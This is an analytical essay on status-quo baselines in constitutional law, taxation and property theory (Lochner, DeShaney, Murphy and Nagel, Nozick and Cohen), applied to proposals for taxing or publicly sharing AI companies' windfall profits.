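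### Bernstein's objections and Sunstein's reply

David Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, rejected three historical claims in Sunstein's 1987 article.

Sunstein claimed that the justices saw the common law as part of nature rather than as something people had made. Bernstein thinks their decisions grew out of a long tradition of natural rights and, to a lesser extent, a suspicion of "class legislation", laws that single out one group for special treatment. A judge in that tradition can know that courts made the law of contract and still believe that it protects a freedom people would have without any court. Pointing out that the state enforces contracts won't change that judge's mind. A critic would have to argue that people have no such natural right, or that an hours law doesn't violate it.

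Sunstein also claimed that the Court was protecting the existing distribution of wealth, but Bernstein offers strong evidence against this. He points out that the Court upheld most of the reform laws it reviewed, including workers' compensation, and that it upheld plainly redistributive laws, often unanimously. By his account, it rejected every other challenge to a maximum-hours law, before and after *Lochner*. In *Holden v. Hardy* (1898), it upheld limits on miners' hours. The justices also relied on *Lochner* and similar cases in two disputes that were not about dividing wealth between employers and workers: *Meyer v. Nebraska*, which concerned a ban on teaching young children foreign languages, and *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, which concerned compulsory attendance at public schools.

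The Court did strike down a minimum wage for women in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), which fits Sunstein's account better. But Bernstein notes that the majority worried that a minimum wage for women alone could easily hurt them. A judge could worry about that without thinking existing wages were natural or fair.

Bernstein also denies the last claim, that the Court abandoned *Lochner* because it realised it had been using government inaction as the baseline. Hughes's remark about a subsidy shows that he understood the argument, but it doesn't explain why the Court changed course. Hughes had already voted to uphold a similar New York law a year earlier, when his side lost. The justice who switched was Owen Roberts, who did not write the opinion.

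In *Reply: Lochnering*, Sunstein (2003) called Bernstein's article extremely valuable and conceded that his own had never been a work of legal history. But he thought Bernstein had left out the Court's narrow view of the "police power", the general power of states to protect health, safety and welfare. He saw that view as closely connected to the Court's use of common-law baselines.

His summary of the period is too strong if it means that the Court never let states limit working hours, given the cases Bernstein cites. A weaker version is easier to defend. The Court accepted dangerous conditions in mines as a reason to limit miners' hours, but the *Lochner* majority found no comparable reason for bakers. In both cases, the legislature had to justify limiting hours, while nobody had to justify contract law leaving them to workers and employers. This gave existing rules an advantage, whatever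 the justices believed about nature or wealth.

If Bernstein is right about the history, reformers can no longer cite 1937 as the moment the Supreme Court recognized that the status quo isn't neutral. But their argument never depended on the justices' motives, and they can still say that a court isn't neutral merely because it prefers an employer's common-law rights to an hours law. The hours law may not be neutral either. *Lochner v. New York: A Centennial Retrospective* (Bernstein 2006) discusses the competing interest groups whose pressure led to the law's passage. Sunstein's argument removes one objection to the law, but it doesn't establish whether the law was good for bakers or what the proper baseline is.

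### Acts and omissions of governments

Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that the moral distinction between acts and omissions does not apply to governments. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull him out. If the same held for governments, a state could admit that its inaction was a choice and still say that it needs less justification than action. But Sunstein and Vermeule argue that while a private person can stay uninvolved, a government is always choosing among policies that permit, forbid or discourage what other people do. They conclude that if executions deter enough murders, the death penalty may be morally required, because a state that refuses to execute murderers lets more people die than it spares and can't excuse itself by saying that private criminals did the killing.

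The condition matters because other researchers have sharply disputed the studies of deterrence. Even if the studies were right, an official who orders an execution intends a particular person to die, whereas an official who decides against executions does not intend anyone to die. Citizens also have good reasons to fear a government that may kill whenever its forecasts favour killing. *Killing in Good Conscience*, a reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, similarly argues that their logic would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions. So a government's omissions can be real and serious choices without being as bad as the corresponding acts.

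American constitutional law distinguishes more sharply between government action and inaction. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a Wisconsin father had beaten his young son Joshua into a coma that left him with brain damage. County welfare workers had earlier investigated the father but did not prevent the attack. The Supreme Court held that the county was not liable under the Fourteenth Amendment. Fischel explains that the county would have been liable if its own staff had knocked the boy down the stairs during a visit.

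The majority reasoned that the county had left Joshua no worse off than if it had never become involved. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that neighbours, doctors and the police had passed their suspicions to the welfare department and relied on it to act, so when it did nothing, nobody else stepped in. The majority and Brennan both compared Joshua's position with what would have happened without the department's involvement, but they disagreed about what that would have been. Brennan's argument seems stronger to me, since people who have reported a danger to the responsible agency are less likely to intervene themselves.

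I disagree with Seidman and Tushnet that *Miller* makes the distinction in *DeShaney* empty. Stone held that a legislature may choose between two kinds of property, and that leaving the cedars alone would also have been a choice. He did not say that the orchard owners could have sued Virginia for damages if it had chosen the cedars. A court can accept that a county chose badly and still decide that judges should not make it pay. The *DeShaney* majority left Wisconsin free to create such a liability by statute.

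A stronger reason for caution is that a state answerable in court for every omission would have no limits. Suppose a county receives 500 reports of child abuse a year and has enough staff to investigate 300 of them properly. If each of the remaining reports counted as an assault by the county, it would commit 200 assaults a year however well it chose its cases. It could hire more staff, but only with money that could have gone to hospitals or roads, where people also die for lack of it. And if the state were responsible for every harm it allowed, it would have a reason to supervise nearly everything people do at home.

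These are good reasons to limit what courts can order and to give people a private life that officials leave alone. But they are reasons for particular kinds of inaction, which officials can state and others can dispute. A county can explain why it investigates only the 300 most dangerous cases, but if it investigates only the cases in rich neighbourhoods, it can't justify that by saying it merely failed to act in the poor ones.

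Property disputes are often easier than *DeShaney* because the state does more than stand by. Wisconsin failed to stop Joshua's father, but the police would guard the farm's pump on the reservoir, as they guarded Cobb's factory. Sending the police is an act, so a critic can object to it without claiming that failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it. But the critic needs something like Sunstein and Vermeule's view when a drought causes the harm and the complaint is that the council could have dug a well.

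## Pretax income as a baseline and the taxation of AI windfall profits

In *The Myth of Ownership*, Murphy and Nagel (2002) argue that taxes do not take from people what they already own, because property rights come from a body of law that includes the tax system. They therefore reject the way most people read a payslip, with gross pay as what they earned and tax as the part the government took. Sunstein rejected the baseline in *Lochner* for much the same reason.

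They call the view they oppose "everyday libertarianism". According to *on everyday libertarianism* (2025), it treats the pretax distribution of wealth as the moral baseline for taxation. Robert Nozick, a strict libertarian, held that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. An everyday libertarian may vote for quite high taxes but still thinks they take something that was already hers.

Their argument has four steps:

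1. People earn their pretax incomes in markets that depend on a legal order, with courts, police, contracts and titles.
2. That legal order depends on taxes.
3. Nobody could therefore have earned their present pretax income in a world without taxes.
4. So pretax income cannot be what people owned before taxation began.

Hale had already argued for the first step, and Murphy and Nagel add the link between law and taxes. *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of their book, sums up the result: without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and under anarchy everyone's income would be zero. Murphy and Nagel conclude that people can be entitled only to "what they would be left with after taxes under a legitimate system".

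A world without taxes is an odd comparison, because few tax disputes are about whether to have taxes. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 and pays $12,000 in tax, and the legislature is considering raising her taxes by $1,000. If it drops the plan, the courts will stay open and she will still earn $60,000. She can sensibly say that the increase would cost her $1,000. Murphy and Nagel can agree, since a loss measured from existing law need not violate anyone's rights. They deny only that the whole $60,000 was hers to begin with. Whether she should keep $48,000 or $47,000 depends on how the whole system of taxes, spending and property treats her and everyone else.

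### Horizontal and vertical equity

Tax experts usually judge fairness by two standards that start from pretax income. As *Morals and Markets* (Maultzsch 2004) defines them, *horizontal equity* requires people in sufficiently similar positions to pay the same tax, and *vertical equity* requires higher taxes from people with a greater ability to pay.

Suppose a carpenter and a taxi driver each earn $70,000, and the driver earns that much because his city limits the number of taxi licences. Under horizontal equity, they should pay the same tax. If the city then issues more licences and the driver's earnings fall to $50,000, he loses far more than he would from a small difference in tax. Yet this loss doesn't violate horizontal equity, which applies only to the tax people pay and not to the rule that made the two incomes equal. Murphy and Nagel therefore reject any general requirement that people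 with the same pretax income pay the same tax.

Murphy and Nagel consider three versions of vertical equity and find a similar fault in each. The benefit principle taxes people in proportion to what they get from government, which has to be measured against life without it. Murphy and Nagel follow Thomas Hobbes in supposing that everyone would then be about equally miserable. By that measure, the benefit includes nearly all of a billionaire's fortune and nearly all of a cleaner's wage, and neither person has a separate part made without the government's help. A second version taxes people according to their ability to acquire income and wealth, but a programmer's ability to earn depends partly on copyright law. The third version asks everyone to sacrifice the same amount of welfare. It measures that sacrifice from pretax income, which assumes that the income was theirs to sacrifice.

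Murphy and Nagel would judge the results after tax instead. They favour a society that aims to give everyone a decent minimum of welfare and access to opportunity. A reader can accept their view of baselines and still prefer a different aim, such as the highest total income or the greatest reward for effort.

### One AI company under two laws

An AI company with a model that its rivals can't match might earn $10 billion a year under a law that gives it strong exclusive rights to the model. If the law instead required it to license the model to rivals for a modest fee, it might earn $4 billion. With exclusive rights and a 60% tax on profits, the company would pay $6 billion in tax and keep $4 billion.

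The shareholders do equally well under the licensing law and the tax. Yet people who would say the tax takes $6 billion from the company would probably not say that of a licensing law that had always been in force. Someone who starts from the licensing law could describe exclusive rights as a gift of $6 billion a year, and the tax as a way of getting it back. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned like this when he called low wages a subsidy to employers.

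The two policies differ for everyone else. Licensing brings in competitors, so prices fall and more people can afford to use the model. The tax leaves the price high and gives the government $6 billion to spend. A legislature might have good reasons to prefer either policy, but a refusal to take people's money isn't one of them. A company that had built its model on a promise of exclusive rights would have a grievance about either policy because the rules had changed after it invested.

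The example does not show that $4 billion is the right amount for the company to keep. If its investors would have funded the research only for a profit of at least $5 billion a year, the model would not have existed under either policy.

### Objections to Murphy and Nagel

Schoenblum (2003), in *Myth of Ownership / Myth of Government*, accepts that people need law to produce and keep wealth, but denies that this makes the government the owner, since law would have nothing to protect if nobody worked or invested. He thinks Murphy and Nagel credit the government with all of a joint product. He prefers to describe the state and its citizens as partners who settle their shares through politics. He adds that cheap foreign labour also contributes to American prosperity, so by the same logic foreign governments might have a claim on American taxes.

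Schoenblum is right that dependence doesn't establish ownership. Most of the output would disappear without the state and all of it without the workers, so a test based on dependence credits each side with nearly everything and can't divide the product between them. But Murphy and Nagel can make their case without dividing it. They deny that the company owned its $10 billion before tax, which does not imply that the government owned it. Schoenblum's own picture of partners negotiating their shares supports a similar conclusion, since the partners do not each own the full takings beforehand.

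A different objection is that rights can bind people even though people invented them. Promising is a human practice, but someone who has promised to return a book still has to return it. Maultzsch worries that if property is only a convention, no citizen's moral rights will restrain the state when it expects good results from taking property.

But the rules that give the nurse her salary also require her to pay tax on it, and she can't treat one rule as binding and the other as an intrusion. If the conventions bind, they entitle her to $48,000 after tax, and she can object if officials collect more than the rules allow. Murphy (2005), in *Author's response to the commentators*, accepted that reasonable expectations limit how a government may carry out a reform, but he did not think they made pretax income a baseline for justice.

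*On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* defends Murphy and Nagel's conclusion with a different argument, one that doesn't depend on whether property is a natural right. People may well have a right to the fruits of their labour, but nobody can say what those fruits are without rules about fair bargaining and pricing. This argument seems stronger than Murphy and Nagel's. The AI company's engineers did make the model, but the $10 billion figure depends on both their work and a rule about who else may sell it. *Misled by Property* goes further and treats equating taxation with expropriation as a conceptual mistake, so that justifications of property bear only tangentially on whether a tax is just. If that is correct, defenders of taxation don't need to settle most of the dispute about property.

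Schoenblum also thinks the argument proves too much. Courts and police protect newspapers and churches as well as bank accounts. He asks why, if this protection entitles the government to all wealth, it could not also withdraw every other civil right it enforces. Murphy and Nagel's defenders can answer that the reasons for free speech do not depend on the right having existed before the state. They can also point out that nobody can define a $10 billion profit until the law settles who may copy the model and who may charge for it, whereas a journalist can explain what a censor did to her without mentioning property or tax law.

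Reason's review *Property Wrongs* raises a narrower objection that has some force. Murphy and Nagel write that property rights are "to a large extent" the product of tax policy, which leaves open where the rest comes from. Custom is a plausible source, as the ranchers of Shasta County showed. In that case, people would have some income without a state, and some would have more than others, but custom could account for very little of an AI company's profit.

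### Normal returns and windfalls

If a company has no prior claim to its pretax profits, how much should it keep? Economists often answer by splitting profit into a normal return and rent. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines the normal return as what investors need, given the risk, to make a particular investment. Anything above that is rent, and taxing it doesn't discourage the investment. In theory, the public can therefore take all of the rent in a windfall without reducing production.

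In practice it is hard to tell a windfall from a lucky bet. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth pays back $12 billion, so she has made $2 billion overall, a return of 20%. A tax official who looks only at the tenth company sees a profit of $11 billion on an investment of $1 billion. If he taxes that profit at 50%, she pays $5.5 billion and is left with $6.5 billion, a loss of $3.5 billion on her ten investments. She would not have invested if she had expected this tax.

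Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax that avoids the problem. A cash-flow tax lets investors deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but gives them no deduction for interest. It has to treat gains and losses alike, so the government refunds part of each loss. At a rate of 50%, the government would in effect pay $5 billion of the investor's $10 billion and collect half of the $12 billion. The investor would put in $5 billion and get back $6 billion, which is still a 20% return. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that symmetrical treatment is difficult to put into practice, and refunds to failed AI companies would be unpopular with voters.

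Their rule of thumb also depends on a baseline, because it assumes that investors have a claim to a normal return and nothing more. That claim comes from the need for incentives and has little to do with who owned what before tax, so Murphy and Nagel could accept it.

### Proposals to tax or share AI profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published an early proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, which asked AI companies to commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. A company that does not know whether it will earn such profits can make this promise at little expected cost, but the promise may be harder to enforce once the company has earned them. Korinek and Lockwood still list windfall clauses among the measures to prepare for an economy in which AI does most work.

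By 2026 most proposals involved the government. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centres to public ownership. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes the Vermont senator's bill, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes bills from Senator Mark Kelly and from Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues. In November, Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) analysed a draft by Senator Ron Wyden. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government a stake in his company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

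| Proposal | Base | Rate or share | Trigger | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | Company profits | Whatever the company pledges | Extremely large profits | Profits belong to the company, which gives some away. |
| Sanders bill | Stock in leading AI companies | 50%, once | Annual revenue of at least $200 million | AI draws on a public resource, so the public already has a stake. |
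| Kelly bill | Excess profits | 50% | Profits above a normal level | A company's claim ends at a normal return. |
| Casar bill | Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | Rises with unemployment | Token use | The job market before AI layoffs |
| Wyden draft | Receipts from data centre services | An excise tax, plus the loss of several tax breaks | Sale of the services | The tax code without those breaks |
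| Altman's reported idea | Stock in OpenAI and other leading AI companies | 5% | Agreement with the government | Present ownership, less a gift |
| Korinek and Lockwood, windfall tax | Returns above a threshold | Close to 100% if officials can isolate true rents | Returns pass the threshold | Investors' claim ends at a normal return. |
| Korinek and Lockwood, tax on AI-owned capital | Capital that AI systems control | About 4% a year | AI systems produce most value and absorb much of it | Present title has no weight. |

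Kelly's bill also includes a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue and a tax on AI use, and the money would go into a fund that could pay for retraining. His excess profits tax comes closest to the economists' windfall tax, but the amount owed would depend on how the law defines "excess". Suppose a company has invested $100 billion and earns $25 billion. If the law treats a 10% return as normal, the excess is $15 billion and the tax is $7.5 billion. If it treats 15% as normal, the tax falls to $5 billion. Lobbyists would have good reason to fight over that percentage, as gas companies once fought over a fair return.

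A tax on profits raises little from unprofitable companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to turn a profit, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, and many observers doubted Anthropic's claim of a profitable second quarter in 2026. This helps explain why other proposals are based on revenue, tokens or stock.

The Sanders bill taxes stock. The public fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, which Sanders estimates at more than $1,000 per person. Stock prices include profits that investors expect but companies have not yet earned, so the bill can tax a windfall early. It can also tax an investor's lucky bet. If only the tenth company in the earlier example had grown large enough to pay, the public would receive $6 billion of its $12 billion in stock, and the investor would be left with $6 billion of her $10 billion.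 Unlike a cash-flow tax, the bill gives the government half of a successful investment without making it share the costs. Korinek and Lockwood find that a surprise tax on existing capital distorts investment less than a continuing tax on normal returns. But investors who have seen one surprise tax will prepare for another, and Korinek and Lockwood think fear of expropriation makes such a tax impractical.

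Sanders would reply that the investors never had a full claim to the stock. He says AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and according to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies*, he objects that companies used much of this material without permission or payment. How AI companies acquired their wealth is a question for theories of just acquisition. But even if his account is right, it justifies his bill poorly, because the dividend would go only to Americans although humanity as a whole supplied the knowledge. Schoenblum noticed the same gap in Murphy and Nagel.

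Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Casar's token tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Congress could pass the tax now and leave its size until later by tying the rate to unemployment. This would also change the fallback, because the rate would rise in a slump without another vote. But unemployment is a poor measure of AI profits. The rate would rise in a recession that AI had not caused, and it would stay low if AI companies made large profits while most people kept their jobs.

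Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers use them. If businesses paid the tax too, a law firm would pay it when drafting a contract with AI, and its client, a builder, would pay it again when using AI to plan the work. Both taxes would end up in the price of the house, and firms would have a reason to avoid AI even where it would be cheaper without the tax. Value-added taxes solve this problem by exempting purchases that businesses make from one another. Legislators who want to slow automation might welcome the incentive to avoid AI that Korinek and Lockwood want to prevent. Korinek has argued elsewhere that taxes that discourage companies from replacing workers can be worthwhile when redistribution is costly.

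### When ending a tax break counts as a tax

Wyden's draft would deny data centres several tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $100 million of servers saves $21 million in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total, but at $4.2 million a year. A narrower proposal by Senator Mark Warner would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres only, and Akin cites an estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

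A data centre owner would call this a new $29.9 billion tax, while Ramzanali, who thinks preferential tax policies partly fund the AI boom, would call it the end of a subsidy.

Economists disagree about which kind of tax should serve as the baseline. An immediate deduction for equipment is a tax break compared with an ordinary income tax, under which companies deduct equipment as it wears out, but it is the normal treatment under a cash-flow tax. The dispute is easier to resolve when a company borrows to build. A cash-flow tax would give no deduction for interest, and Korinek and Lockwood note that fast depreciation combined with interest deductions can push the tax on a debt-financed investment below zero. A company taxed this way receives a subsidy under either baseline.

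Wyden is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. Akin expects ending tax breaks to be politically easier than passing his new excise tax, partly because Republicans have introduced bills against data centre incentives too. Voters also favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures Akin mentions. Until Congress acts, companies that build data centres can keep deducting the full cost of their servers.

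### Taxing capital that AI systems control

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant possibility, in which AI systems produce most of the economy's output and nearly all of it is reinvested, either by the systems themselves or by a few owners who already consume as much as they want. A tax on wages would then raise almost nothing and a tax on consumption would miss most of the output, so the government would have to tax the capital itself.

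They compare the problem to harvesting a tree that is still growing. In their model, *K* is the capital that AI systems control and *A* is what each unit yields in a year, including whatever is left of the unit itself. The systems spend some of this on their own purposes and keep a share γ, so γ*AK* remains. The government takes a fraction τ of that for people to consume, and the rest becomes next year's capital:

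- people's consumption this year = τγ*AK*
- next year's capital = (1 − τ)γ*AK*

A higher τ gives people more now and less later. Let β be the weight that people give to next year's welfare compared with this year's, and suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The best constant rate then maximises

ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] ln(1 − τ),

and the answer is τ = 1 − β. If people value next year at 96% of this year, the rate is 4%.

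With γ*A* = 1.2, $100 of capital grows to $120 in the first year. A 4% tax gives people $4.80 of that and leaves $115.20 as capital. A 50% tax gives them $60 but shrinks the capital to $60. Given the assumption about welfare, the best rate doesn't depend on how productive AI is. Under another common assumption, in which people are less willing to put off consumption, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11%.

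This calculation gives no weight to the welfare of the AI systems, or of the few owners they represent in the model, or to who holds title to the capital. This is roughly Murphy and Nagel's approach in mathematical form, since the planner compares results for people without considering how far each result departs from pretax holdings. The low rate also shows that people who own no AI capital can gain by leaving most of it to grow. But the model assumes that the government can still collect the tax decades later, when someone else controls nearly all the capital.

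Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. According to the editor's note to *Public finance in the age of AI*, the company had no input into the analysis.

### Public stakes and capital accounts

Governments can also share in AI profits as shareholders. The usual model is Norway's oil fund, which Prospect puts at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Norway built its fund from oil revenue, but the US government runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares, which is part of the appeal of having the companies hand over shares instead.

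In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered Altman's idea of giving the government 5% of OpenAI. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund. A month earlier, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) had reported that President Trump planned to discuss public equity with AI companies, although no legal mechanism for it existed. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or roughly $125 for each American, and the 50% Sanders wants is worth $425 billion. Altman's idea treats the company as belonging to its shareholders, who would choose to give part of it away, while the Sanders bill treats half of it as owed to the public.

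The government has already used two other baselines. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, partly to give taxpayers a return on federal funding, so it paid for its shares. In January 2026 it began requiring a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China as a condition of export approval. Mint puts the share at an estimated 15% to 20%. If the baseline is a ban on these sales, permission to sell is a benefit the government can charge for, but if the baseline is free trade, the same payment is an export tax.

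Anthropic proposed capital accounts in June 2026, along with wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* listed these measures without giving rates or triggers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also raised the possibility of a universal basic income. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a similar idea, Universal Basic Capital, under which everyone would own some equity in AI companies.

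The effect of "capital accounts" on existing shareholders depends heavily on who pays for the shares. If the government buys them at market price with general tax revenue, existing shareholders lose nothing beyond their ordinary tax bills, and workers help pay for the accounts. If a company with 100 shares has to issue another 100 to the public for free, its existing shareholders end up with half of the company, as they would under the Sanders bill.

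Public ownership also gives the government a reason to protect the companies it regulates. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Suppose a safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion. A government that owned 5% of the company would lose $4.25 billion on its shares, and one that owned half would lose $42.5 billion. Either could delay the loss by postponing the rule. Sanders would give an independent commission the power to vote the public's shares against harmful decisions. His fund would therefore have more control over the companies than Altman's, but it would also lose far more if those votes reduced the companies' value.

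## Historical entitlement theory and the ownership of AI wealth

Murphy and Nagel judge a tax system by what people have after tax. Robert Nozick thought such judgments leave out the most important thing about a fortune, which is how its owner got it. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he objected even to the phrase "distributive justice", because it suggests that somebody hands out wealth and may have divided it badly. In a free society, he wrote, people get what they have from others, through exchange or as gifts.

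Nozick's entitlement theory has three principles. *Justice in acquisition* covers how people may come to own things that nobody owned before. *Justice in transfer* covers how they may pass things on. Sales and gifts qualify, while theft, fraud, enslavement and forcibly shutting out competitors do not. *Justice in rectification* covers what people owe when someone has gained a holding in a way the first two principles forbid. If nobody had ever done so, people would be entitled to exactly those holdings that reached them through just acquisitions and transfers.

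Suppose that Ida has $10 and Cobb has $5 today, and that tomorrow Ida has $5 and Cobb has $10. Nozick would want to know whether Cobb won the $5 from Ida at cards or took it from her coat, while someone who looks only at the division of money would see no reason to prefer either day. If Cobb took it, he couldn't justify keeping it by saying that Ida might have given it to him. Nozick points out that a thief's victims also could have given him the loot, but didn't.

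### Wilt Chamberlain

Nozick's best-known example begins with whatever distribution the reader thinks fair, perhaps equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people attend over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend some of it to watch him. Everyone who stayed at home has what they had before. Nozick asked how the new distribution could be unjust.

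He was arguing against what he called patterned principles, which require people's shares to match some measure such as need, merit or usefulness to society. Free choices will soon upset any such pattern. A government that wants to preserve the pattern must either stop people from making these payments or keep taking the money back.

Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example assumes that the fans' original shares came with an unlimited right to pass them on. If everyone had known from the start that large incomes would be taxed at 30%, the fans would have bought their tickets under that rule, and Chamberlain would be entitled to $175,000 of the $250,000. Nozick therefore needs a separate argument for full ownership, because the example alone is a stronger objection to permanent equality than to a tax announced in advance.

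### The Lockean proviso

A chain of just transfers has to start with a first owner, who did not get the property from anyone else. John Locke thought that people came to own land by mixing their labour with it. Nozick doubted this, and asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste his juice. He thought it mattered more whether claiming something made other people worse off. Before someone claims a field, everyone is at liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to use it, but afterwards everyone else has a duty to keep off.

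Locke required people to leave "enough and as good" for others. A strict reading of this condition might rule out all permanent property. Suppose land runs out and Z finds none left to claim. Y, who took the last plot, left Z worse off, so Y's claim was invalid. But X, who took the second-to-last plot, left Y unable to make a valid claim, so X's claim was invalid too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first settler's.

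Nozick avoided this by adopting a weaker condition, which he called the Lockean proviso. Taking ownership of a thing must not leave others worse off because they can no longer *use* it freely, but losing the chance to *own* it doesn't count as a loss. An owner who would otherwise breach the proviso can satisfy it by compensating the people affected. Nozick also excluded losses from competition, so a baker who loses customers to a new bakery can't use that loss to challenge the new owner's claim to the flour.

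The proviso has its own baseline, which is how people would have fared if the thing had stayed unowned and open to all. Nozick admitted that this baseline was very low compared with what a society with private property produces, and he expected owners to violate the proviso only in catastrophes. Nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The same limit applies to the owner of one of many water holes if all the others dry up, unless the owner's special precautions saved it. By this reasoning, a drought that left the smallholders with nothing else to drink could limit the farm's right to pump from the reservoir, even if the farm had done nothing wrong.

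### Cohen's two-person example

In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, G. A. Cohen (1986) argued that Nozick had set this baseline too low. Cohen was a socialist whose convictions Nozick's book had shaken, and he accepted, for the sake of argument, Nozick's premise that people own themselves.

Cohen imagined two people, A and B, who live off land they hold in common. A then claims so much of it that B can't survive on the rest, and hires B for a wage. Output rises because A is a good organiser.

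| What happens to the land | Bushels for A | Bushels for B |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in common. | 100 | 100 |
| A claims it. | 150 | 110 |
| B claims it and organises as well as A. | 110 | 150 |
| B claims it and organises much better than A. | 155 | 170 |

A's claim satisfies the proviso, because B gets 110 bushels instead of 100. But Nozick compares A's claim only with leaving the land in common. If B had claimed it first, B could have had 150. Cohen asked why B should have to accept "first come, first served", especially since B may have held back out of consideration for A. In the last row, both would have been better off if B had taken the land, yet the proviso still lets A keep B out. The proviso would protect A's claim even if B were the only good organiser and A hired B to plan the work.

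Cohen thought Locke's own condition was much stricter than Nozick's. Locke compared a legitimate claim to drinking from a full river, which leaves everyone else exactly where they were. But B has lost a chance worth 40 bushels, and Cohen hadn't counted the burden on B of taking orders. Mises Wire quotes Cohen's former student Michael Otsuka as saying that Nozick's version would let one person claim all the land, provided she hired everyone else at a wage that left them no worse off.

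One of the alternatives Otsuka lists in an article with two colleagues would let people claim resources if they pay everyone an equal share of the resources' competitive value. If A and B organise equally well, owning the land is worth 40 bushels a year more than working on it, so the owner would pay the other person 20 and each would have 130. If one of them organised better, a claim would still reward that skill.

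The libertarian article *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* replies that a world with two people and one owner is a peculiar case. This is a good answer to another of Cohen's arguments, that self-ownership means little to someone who can do nothing without a landowner's permission. With thousands of owners, B can leave A and work for someone else. But the complaint about the baseline doesn't depend on there being only two people. If somebody else would have claimed the land next week, comparing the result with a world where nobody ever claims it still exaggerates how much the first claimant benefited everyone.

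The article then grants Cohen's criticism of the proviso and defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that acquisition needs no proviso at all. In *Libertarianism vs. Marxism*, Narveson (1998) denies that there are "natural" resources to share out, because people have to work on things before they are useful. This is plausible for oil a mile underground, but less so for the common land where A and B were each growing 100 bushels before A fenced it off.

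### Holdings with an unjust or unknown history

Under Nozick's theory, people are entitled to their holdings only if those holdings came about justly. Current ownership or a court-registered title does not in itself create any entitlement. The theory therefore does not support status quo neutrality unless someone shows that present holdings meet this condition, although people often cite Nozick in defence of existing property.

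Nozick never worked out the principle of rectification. He thought it would use the best available estimate of what would have happened without the injustice. Suppose that Cobb's grandfather got a field from Ida's grandmother by forging a deed. If he hadn't, there is a 50% chance that her family would still own the field, now worth $100,000, and a 50% chance that they would have sold it and spent the money. One way to settle the claim is to pay the expected value, $50,000. Nozick asked how far back such claims should go and what the descendants of wrongdoers owe, but he didn't answer. (Jeremy Waldron later argued that changed circumstances can put an end to some of them.)

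For most old wealth, nobody could make this calculation. Nozick suggested that a society with little historical information might use a rule of thumb instead, organising itself to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. The rule assumes that victims of injustice generally end up poorer than they would have been, and that the worst-off group is the most likely to include victims of the worst injustices or their descendants. Nozick warned that this particular rule might be implausible. He also thought that socialism would be too severe a punishment "for our sins", though past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state in the short run.

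He also conceded that, without a full account of how to rectify past injustices in a given society, nobody could use his theory to condemn any scheme of transfer payments there, unless it was clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. A company that appeals to Nozick against a tax on windfall profits therefore has to address its own history and that of its investors' money first. But the concession doesn't justify every tax, because money raised to repair an injustice should go, as nearly as possible, to the people who suffered it.

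### Who owns the AI companies

Nobody can trace most land to its first owner, but the main AI companies are young and much of their history is on record. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit foundation would own 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI was then valued at $500 billion, which made these stakes worth about $130 billion, $135 billion and $235 billion. Later share sales diluted the stakes, but the valuation had risen to about $850 billion by mid-2026. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, and the restructuring gave him none.

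Much of the stock in AI companies belongs to other technology companies, investment funds and a charity, so an inventor who, like Chamberlain, grew rich from his own work poorly represents AI's owners. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings that the New York Times reported in March 2025. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes with only about 13% of the shares.

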